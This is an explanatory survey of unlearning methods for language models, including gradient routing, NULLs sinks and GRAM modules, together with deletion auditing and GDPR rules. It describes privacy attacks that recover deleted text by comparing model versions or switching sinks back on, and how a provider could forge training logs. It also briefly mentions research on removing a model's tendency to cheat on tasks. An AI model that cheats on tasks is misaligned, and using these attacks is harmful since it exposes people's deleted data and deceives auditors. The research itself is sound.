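Training a separate part of the model on each source makes deletion exact, but the parts can't learn from one another's data. Training one network on pooled data allows that learning but makes deletion hard. In NULLs (Natively Unlearnable LLMs), a design from June 2026, all sources train a shared backbone of neurons, and each source also activates a small subset of additional neurons, called sinks, which a pseudo-random rule assigns to it. To remove a source, the provider stops using its combination of sinks. This takes no further training and works for sources as small as one Wikipedia article, but the resulting model only approximates one retrained without the source.

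A neuron here is a hidden unit in a feedforward network. It responds to a pattern in the layer's input and adds its own pattern to the output, so switching it off removes what it adds.

### Earlier ways of confining knowledge

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In this method, the developer chooses which weights each piece of training text may change. The whole network still makes the prediction, but a mask blocks the gradient from reaching the other weights. In one test, the researchers added neurons to a small model, trained it on children's stories, and sent updates from the stories about trees and forests to the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons.

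When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more knowledge of forests than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the new neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves smaller errors for the other weights to learn from.

The deletion also harmed the rest of the model. In a larger model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the neurons for virology raised the loss on text about dangerous biology by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94. Brief fine-tuning on web text, followed by retraining on two biology examples, reduced these increases to 0.18 for the biology text and 0.03 for the web text.

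In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) explain part of the harm. They used gradient masks to make repeated stories train only a reserved group of neurons. The model learned less well than an ordinary one, and deleting the reserved neurons made it worse. They proved that, in a simple linear network, deleting these neurons does not give the same model as training without the repeated example. The reserved neurons are active while the others train, so their output changes the errors that the others learn from.

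Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets every text train the shared neurons, but each text activates only a fixed subset of the sinks. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting all the sinks after training closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still benefited from the repetition, since they predicted new stories better than a model that had seen each training story only once. The same three researchers then developed NULLs, which can switch off one source's sinks and keep the others in use.

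Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved gradient routing for removing a whole subject, an approach known as knowledge localization. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the training program switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

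They then tested how quickly further training would restore the lost knowledge:

| How biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Knowledge localization | 350 |

Localization also kept more of the related knowledge in medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did. However, an ordinary model would have reached the same loss on general text with about 5 percent less computation.

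Some information still leaks into the other weights when labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would have after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled total.

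Approximate unlearning methods also work better when knowledge is separated during training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used Shilov and colleagues' method to train six models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. The researchers left the reserved weights in place and applied three standard unlearning methods. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the best-separated models. The difference was much smaller with the third method.

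### Why unique facts settle in the sinks

A small extension of the one-weight model shows how NULLs separates knowledge. Suppose 99 sources share one weight, and each source also has its own sink weight. The model's answer for a source is the shared weight plus that source's sink weight. Each example moves both weights by a quarter of the error, so the answer again moves halfway towards the example. All the weights start at 0, and training cycles through the sources until every answer is right.

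| Training examples | Shared weight | Source A's sink | Each other sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's example is 4, the other 98 are 0 | 0.04 | 3.96 | −0.04 |
| All 99 are 4 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the first row, only source A contains the fact. A's example pushes the shared weight up, but the other 98 push it back down. They don't change A's sink, so nearly all of the fact ends up there. In the second row, every source contains the fact, so they all push the shared weight the same way. It soon gives nearly the right answer, which leaves little for the sinks to learn.

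Running the model with another source's sink switches off source A. In the first row, the output is then 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, exactly what a model trained without A would output. In the second row, the output is still 4 because the other sources also contain the fact.

The weights in the first row still differ from those of a model trained without A, whose weights would all be 0. Training on A left 0.04 in the shared weight, and every other sink shifted by −0.04 to compensate. The remaining model gives the right answers but doesn't meet the definition of exact deletion. Interactions in a real network are far more complicated, so even its answers might not match those of a model trained without A.

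Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for memorization sinks in a simplified network. Memorization of repeated text builds up in both the shared neurons and the sinks, and training on other text gradually erodes it. The shared neurons are active at every step, so they erode continually, while a sink erodes only when the model trains on another text that uses it. In the NULLs model of Wikipedia, a given sink is active for 1.25 percent of articles, so other articles disturb it 80 times less often than they disturb a shared neuron.

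### Six million articles and 8,000 sinks

The Wikipedia model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and treats each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Every article uses 100 sinks. Giving each article 100 sinks of its own would take 600 million, so the articles have to share. With randomly chosen subsets, two articles have on average

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common, and each sink serves

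6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000

articles.

This is why the provider can't simply erase an article's sinks. Setting all 100 to zero would take at least one sink from about 72 percent of the other articles, or 4.3 million. The average article would lose only 1.25 of its 100 sinks, which might do little harm. But after 55 such deletions, half of the pool would be gone, and after 366, about 99 percent.

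NULLs therefore leaves the sinks in place and stops using the deleted article's combination of sinks. What the model learned from that article remains in its weights, mixed with what 75,000 articles contributed to each sink. Another article's combination still activates an average of 1.25 of the deleted article's sinks.

Anyone who has the weights and knows the combination could also switch it back on. In the larger experiments with memorization sinks, a fixed formula computed each document's combination from its text. If a provider assigned the sinks in NULLs that way and published the weights, someone with a copy of the deleted article could work out which sinks to activate. In FlexOlmo, by contrast, the provider can erase an owner's expert completely, because no other source uses it.

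The shared neurons and the attention layers also trained on every article, so to delete an article exactly, the provider would have to retrain the whole network without it. NULLs offers a way to avoid that retraining, and the argument for it depends on how closely the model behaves like a retrained one.

### Removing Wikipedia articles

An experiment tested this by comparing a NULLs model of 1 billion weights, trained on 32 billion tokens, with a model retrained without the target articles. The comparison used three kinds of fact from those articles. Unique facts appear only in the target article, shared facts also appear elsewhere, and inferred facts are ones a model can work out from related text.

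The measure was again a truth ratio, but unlike TOFU's it is high when the model has learned the fact. With the target article's sinks on, the model scored high on the unique facts. With them off, its score on those facts fell to about the level of the retrained model, while its scores on inferred and shared facts stayed about the same. Gradient-based unlearning methods removed the shared facts, which a retrained model keeps, as fast as the facts they were meant to remove. These comparisons use average scores, so they can't rule out that the NULLs model retained information from a particular article.

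In further experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, using 250 sinks per article instead of 50 raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 with the article's sinks on, so the model had learned much more from the articles. Using more sinks had no consistent effect on what the model retained with them off, as long as the proportion of overlap stayed the same.

More overlap caused some leakage. With a smaller pool, each sink serves more articles and other training text disturbs it more often, so slightly more of what is specific to an article ends up in the shared neurons instead of the sinks. The gap between the switched-off and retrained models widened but remained small at every pool size tested.

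### The Harry Potter novels as training data

The NULLs version of the Harry Potter test is harder than SILO's, because the network itself trained on the novels. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on all seven books and 3.8 billion tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more source. They also trained a second model of the same size on only the web pages.

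With the books' sinks off, the NULLs model had about the same loss on the novels as the second model and did about as well on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them. Given the opening words of the first novel, it wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with the sinks on, and about a city council with them off.

The researchers then tried to recover the text in two ways. First, they ran an automated search for short prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the novels. Finding such prompts was about as hard as it was for the model that had never been trained on the novels. Second, they fine-tuned the models on part of the novels and measured the loss on another part. The NULLs model relearned at the same pace as the model trained only on web pages. In an ordinary model unlearned with negative preference optimization, 10 steps of fine-tuning undid the unlearning.

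That is a much better result than approximate methods usually get, and the comparison with a retrained model strengthens the evidence. But the relearning test only covers an attacker who leaves the sinks off. Someone with the full weights could skip the fine-tuning and try switching the sinks on.

The test also used one large, distinctive source among 5,001. A single article among 6 million has much less text and shares its sinks with many more sources, so the relearning result may not hold for the Wikipedia model.

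### Effect on general ability

NULLs was about as accurate as a standard model with the same number of weights on four multiple-choice tests:

| Test | NULLs | Standard model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.428 | 0.434 | about 0.25 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.50 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.50 |
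| SciQ (science questions) | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.555 | about 0.38 |

The differences are too small to favour either model. Both are close to guessing on Winogrande, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss of ability. The results show no obvious loss of performance at this size, but they provide little evidence about larger models, which were not tested.

### Choosing the source for each query

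Before a NULLs model can answer, the system must choose which source's sinks to switch on. The proposed system averages the model's internal representations of each source's text into one list of numbers, does the same for the user's input, and picks the source with the most similar list. If that source has been deleted, it picks the next-closest one. In the experiments, "off" means that the next-closest source's sinks were on, so the experiments did not measure how the model behaves with all sinks off.

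For the main Wikipedia tests, the researchers switched on the target article's sinks directly, so the scores don't measure how often the system would find the right article by itself. Choosing the wrong article could make the model fail to recall something it had learned. The system also activates only one source at a time, which is a problem for questions that draw on several articles. The researchers leave such questions to future work.

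The provider also has to define the sources before training. It can later switch off several sources together, such as all of one publisher's articles, but if a source is a cluster of web pages, it can't remove one page without switching off the whole cluster. The researchers tested only articles and topic clusters as sources, and they note that copyright claims might call for sources defined by author or publisher.

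For a few sensitive subjects, a provider could avoid overlap by giving each subject its own module. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) does this with a method called GRAM, which adds a small group of neurons to each layer for every subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and it trains the shared weights with a probability that the developer sets. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had about the same effect as leaving its subject out of training.

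In Roland and colleagues' experiment on dangerous subjects, half of the updates from those subjects also reached the shared weights, so removal was not exact. They found that letting more updates through makes the model better at the subject but harder to separate from it. Setting the probability of letting an update through to zero would block this route. GRAM also switches on a random module during some training on general text, which lets the module influence the shared weights indirectly. With both settings at zero and the training schedule held fixed, removing a module would be exact for the same reason as in an untuned FlexOlmo model.

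Neither NULLs nor GRAM has a tested way to turn the pretrained model into a chat model. Ordinary fine-tuning could move source-specific knowledge from the sinks into the shared weights, for example by training the model to give answers that it could otherwise give only with a particular source switched on. The NULLs paper suggests adding a term to the training loss to discourage such changes, and Roland and colleagues leave instruction tuning as an open question. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing during reinforcement learning in models with up to 8 billion weights, but to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks rather than to keep millions of pretraining sources apart.

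## What exact deletion leaves unsolved

Exact deletion produces the same model as training without the deleted records. That model may still quote a withdrawn novel or output a former user's address if the same text remains elsewhere in the training data. Other problems arise when a request doesn't fit the partition, when people base their requests on what the model reveals, or when an owner wants proof of deletion.

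### Copies in other sources

If a publisher withdraws a novel, the provider can drop the expert trained on that publisher's books. But other sources may still include reviews that quote the novel, study guides that reprint passages and fan sites that retell the plot. A model trained without the publisher's files would have learned from these too, which is probably why the retrained model in the MUSE benchmark could still answer some questions about the Harry Potter novels.

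Sorting errors have the same effect. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to pick FlexOlmo's news data out of the web collection that also supplied the public data. If such a collection held a million news articles and the classifier found 95 percent of them, the other 50,000 could remain in the public model's training data, and dropping the news expert would not remove their influence on that model.

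The usual remedy is deduplication, which means finding repeated text before training. Software can find exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of documents, and near copies by counting the word sequences they share. The provider can then keep one copy in one removable part, or list every source that holds the text so that a deletion request covers them all. Neither matching method reliably catches paraphrases or translations. A one-line quotation in a review is usually too short to flag, and cutting it would alter the work of a reviewer who never asked for deletion.

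Deduplication across sources can also make later deletions inexact. Suppose two newspapers print the same agency story, the provider keeps only the first newspaper's copy, and the first newspaper then withdraws. Retraining from scratch without the first newspaper would have kept the second's copy, so the provider has to retrain the second newspaper's expert with the story included. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* describes a similar case with a Lego castle built from friends' blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and only one is in the castle, the builder could return the spare and leave the castle alone. That might be a fair exchange in a pooled network, but in a partitioned model it would leave the story in the first newspaper's expert. Deduplicating only within each source avoids this problem but leaves duplicates across sources.

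Text that the model wrote before a deletion can also carry a source's influence. Suppose a provider uses a model with eight experts to write practice questions, trains its next public model on them, and later drops the news expert. The questions may repeat what that expert had learned, and every part built on the new public model now depends on them. S K and colleagues handled a similar problem in distillation by logging which shards taught which. A provider could log which experts were active when the model wrote each text. Text written with only the public and news experts could go into the news expert's training data and be deleted with it, while text written with all eight would depend on every owner's data. But the provider could not use this log to trace text that users post on the web and a later crawl collects.

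### Requests that cut across the partition

A person who asks for deletion may have records in many parts of the model. If m records fall at random into S shards, they affect as many shards on average as a batch of m separate requests would:

S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^m).

| Records belonging to one person | Shards affected, out of 20 | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
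| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |

When someone with 50 records requests deletion, splitting the data into 20 shards saves almost no retraining. With 100 shards, the same request would affect about 40 percent of the data, but each model would have only a fifth as much data to learn from.

The provider can solve this by grouping each person's records in one shard, using a fixed formula to compute the shard from the account number. A deletion request then affects only one of the 20 shards, however many records it covers. Because the assignment depends only on the account number, deleting one person's records doesn't move anyone else's, and the deletion stays exact.

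Grouping records by person requires the provider to know who each record belongs to before training, and to keep that link for as long as the model is in use. Very active users can make some shards much larger than others. Many records also concern several people. An email has a sender and a recipient, and a news article may name a dozen people who have no account with the provider. If seven newspapers reported on someone and each newspaper has its own expert, deleting those articles means retraining all seven experts.

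Bourtoule and colleagues' method of sharding by expected requests groups people who are likely to leave, which is not quite the same as grouping by person. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* describes using such predictions to put the records most likely to need deleting in the last slices, where deletion requires the least retraining. A provider could combine both methods with grouping by person, using one estimate of how likely each person is to request deletion.

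### Requests that depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of something the model revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such requests can break SISA's guarantee even if the provider follows the procedure perfectly.

After a deletion, SISA keeps the remaining records in their original, randomly assigned shards, while a full retraining would assign them again at random. If the deletion request doesn't depend on the original assignment, the kept assignment has the same distribution as a new one. But the model's answers depend on the assignment, so people who see those answers before choosing what to delete can make choices that depend on it too. The kept assignment then no longer has the same distribution as a new one.

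Gupta and colleagues give an example with three shards and a dataset that contains every example twice. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples in its shard and a dummy answer for all others. The majority vote is right only when an example's two copies fall in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. With 300 pairs, the ensemble gets about 200 right. If the owners of exactly those 200 pairs ask for deletion, each remaining example has both copies in the same shard, so the ensemble gets all 100 wrong. A full retraining would assign the remaining copies to shards again and get about 67 right.

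The effect also appeared in real networks. Gupta and colleagues trained SISA ensembles with two and six shards on three image datasets and made the constituent models public. They guessed each picture's shard from how confident each model was about it, then deleted the pictures they placed in half of the shards. If the guarantee held, the models from the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others half the time, but the measured frequency was clearly different.

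Their solution uses differential privacy to hide the random choices made in training, rather than the training records it usually protects. The provider adds randomness to the vote so that published answers reveal little about those choices, which makes deletion requests based on the answers nearly independent of the choices. The resulting guarantee is weaker than exact deletion. It limits how much more likely any outcome can be after deletion than after full retraining, with small allowances for exceptions.

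Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and the provider must retrain everything when the budget runs out. Gupta and colleagues' formula allows

ε² / (8 · ε′² · ln(1/δ))

answers between retrainings, where ε is the total budget, ε′ is the privacy setting for each answer and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, that is about 2,260 answers. But with the simplest private voting method they mention, this setting would make a label with all 20 votes only about 1 percent more likely to win than a label with none. They acknowledge that their theorems don't give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, much less noise was enough to defeat the attack at a modest cost in accuracy, which is encouraging but covers only that attack.

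Models partitioned by data owner should be less exposed, because no random draw decides which expert gets which record. But training each expert still involves chance, for example in the order of the batches. Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods withstand requests of this kind, so a provider could fix the random seeds in advance and define deletion by comparison with a run that uses the same seeds.

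Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, make the more basic objection that even a perfect match with retraining may not protect a deleted record. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2}, which sums to −1, or {−2, 1, 2}, which sums to 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. This leaves {2} from the first dataset and {−2} from the second. Someone who knows how people react can therefore tell from the final sum alone whether the dataset once held −1 or 1, although both deletions were exact.

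Something similar could happen if a model exposed one member of a small community and many others then left. The community's absence from the next model would be a clue. Partitioning the model can't prevent this, because the information passes through other people's decisions. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records also requires privacy for the records that remain, so that people have less to react to.

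### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Deleting a record can reveal that it was in the training data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether someone who could query a classifier before and after full retraining could tell that a particular record had been deleted. It measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

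On census data, an ordinary attack on the original decision tree scored 0.497, while comparing the two versions scored 0.882. The risk varied widely between models. For one image network trained on CIFAR-10, the comparison raised the score from 0.630 to 0.881, but for a small network trained on handwritten digits it reached only 0.511. The attack was weaker against SISA with five shards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which dilutes the effect of any one record. The attack was also weaker when the provider deleted many records at once. Publishing only the predicted label or training with differential privacy prevented the attack.

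In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a similar leak in language models. They fine-tuned two models on all the data, then started again from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuned with a tenth of the data removed. The attacker knew the first part of each deleted text and tried to recover the rest. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered word for word.

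| Data | Model | Old version only | Both versions | New version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 0.4 |
| BBC news | Llama2-7B | 38.4 | 43.8 | 1.3 |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Invented authors | Llama2-7B | 9.3 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 6.9 | 19.2 | 0.9 |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0.6 |

The last column suggests that deletion works well against someone who has only the new version. The risk comes from the old version, and it is greater when someone has both. On synthetic medical records, having both versions raised the recovery rate from 14 to 21 percent. Adding unrelated training data to disguise the change barely helped. Adding noise during training helped only at levels that removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

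If a modular model has been published, an attacker gains little by comparing the versions before and after a deletion, because anyone who saved the old version already has the deleted expert. A provider that keeps the weights private can probably limit what the comparison leaks by returning text without probabilities and by handling deletions in batches, though batching makes people wait. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) warns that access to both versions also exposes records that stayed in the training data, and that people who request deletion typically have this access.

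Chourasia and Shah leave such comparisons out of their analysis, arguing that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. That is a reasonable limit on what a deletion method has to achieve, but someone could still recover a patient's records this way.

### Showing outsiders that the deletion happened

An owner who receives the new weights can't tell from them whether the provider deleted anything, because different datasets can produce the same weights. A training log doesn't prove deletion either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* shows how a dishonest provider could fake one by taking the real log and replacing each batch that contained the record it was asked to delete with another batch that would have moved the weights almost identically. The provider wouldn't have to change the model.

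The researchers tried this on a small network for handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitute batches that left the weights within about 0.000001 of where the original batches left them. Larger batches were easier to fake. They conclude that a provider can only show that it followed a particular procedure, and that outsiders have to audit that procedure.

Later work suggests that faking a log is harder than this. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves, for several kinds of model, that very few possible data points could replace a given one, and that their number shrinks quickly as the auditor demands a closer match. A forger would probably need unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. The paper also cites Baluta and colleagues, who found that tiny rounding errors grow during training and make a perfect forgery unrealistic.

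The risk of forgery therefore depends largely on how close a match the auditor can demand. Hardware differences force the auditor to tolerate some mismatch, which a forger can exploit. The replay method in *Unlearning at Scale* reproduced every weight to the last bit on the same hardware and software, so an auditor with the same set-up could demand a perfect match. But the auditor would have to repeat the training, or at least a random sample of its steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, and aims to make them resistant to forged batches.

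An auditor can also look for evidence that a method fails. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches, delete that half, and try to guess from the result which batches were in it. Doing reliably better than chance gives a lower bound on ε, the parameter that limits how far the result can differ from retraining. The bounds were very small for methods with proven guarantees and often above 50 for methods without them. At ε = 50, some outcome could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. A small bound doesn't prove that a method works, because a better attack might succeed. The test also requires many training runs, and because it examines only the algorithm, it can't show that a company ran that algorithm on a particular customer's data.

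With a partitioned model, less of the provider's deletion claim has to be taken on trust. Before any deletion, the provider could publish a digital fingerprint of each part. An auditor could later check that the deleted expert is missing from the running model and that every other part is unchanged. Checking whether those other parts ever trained on the deleted data would still require an audit of their training. The fingerprints also can't prove that the provider kept no backup of the expert.

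### What European law requires

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase personal data about them without undue delay. The right applies on certain grounds, such as when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data, or when the use was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. An organisation that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request, which could matter for published experts.

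The article does not mention trained models, and regulators have disagreed about whether it applies to them. In draft guidance from 2020, quoted by Gupta and colleagues, the United Kingdom's regulator said that erasure might require retraining or deleting the model. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

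The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a position between these in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. The Board says regulators must judge each case separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those data from it, or obtain them through queries, using any means reasonably likely to be used. The regulation does not apply to operating an anonymous model.

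This test depends on what someone could recover from a model, whereas exact deletion concerns the data used to train it. After a person's posts have been exactly deleted, a model may still reveal their address because it learned it from a news article. A model that trained on the posts might also pass the test if nobody could recover anything about the person from it. Removing a source is therefore good evidence that the source's own records are gone, but it doesn't show whether the model still contains personal data about the same people.

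Article 17 also protects individuals, not publishers, so a newspaper that wants its articles removed has to rely on copyright or a contract. The provider can meet that request fairly directly by dropping the newspaper's expert. A person named in the articles has a claim that may cover many sources, as well as the public model. Partitioning by publisher helps that person only if the provider can find every relevant record and retrain each affected part.

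Being able to remove part of a model may be most useful when someone collected a whole dataset unlawfully. According to the Board's opinion, regulators can order the unlawfully processed part of a dataset erased or, if that isn't possible, the entire dataset or the model itself. If one expert contains everything the model learned from the unlawful data, a regulator would have less reason to order the rest of the model erased.

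In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the regulation, including a rule for sensitive data (such as health information) that remain in a model despite efforts to keep them out. Developers would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing them. Removable experts reduce the effort, so a provider that uses them might find it harder to claim this exception than one with a monolithic network.
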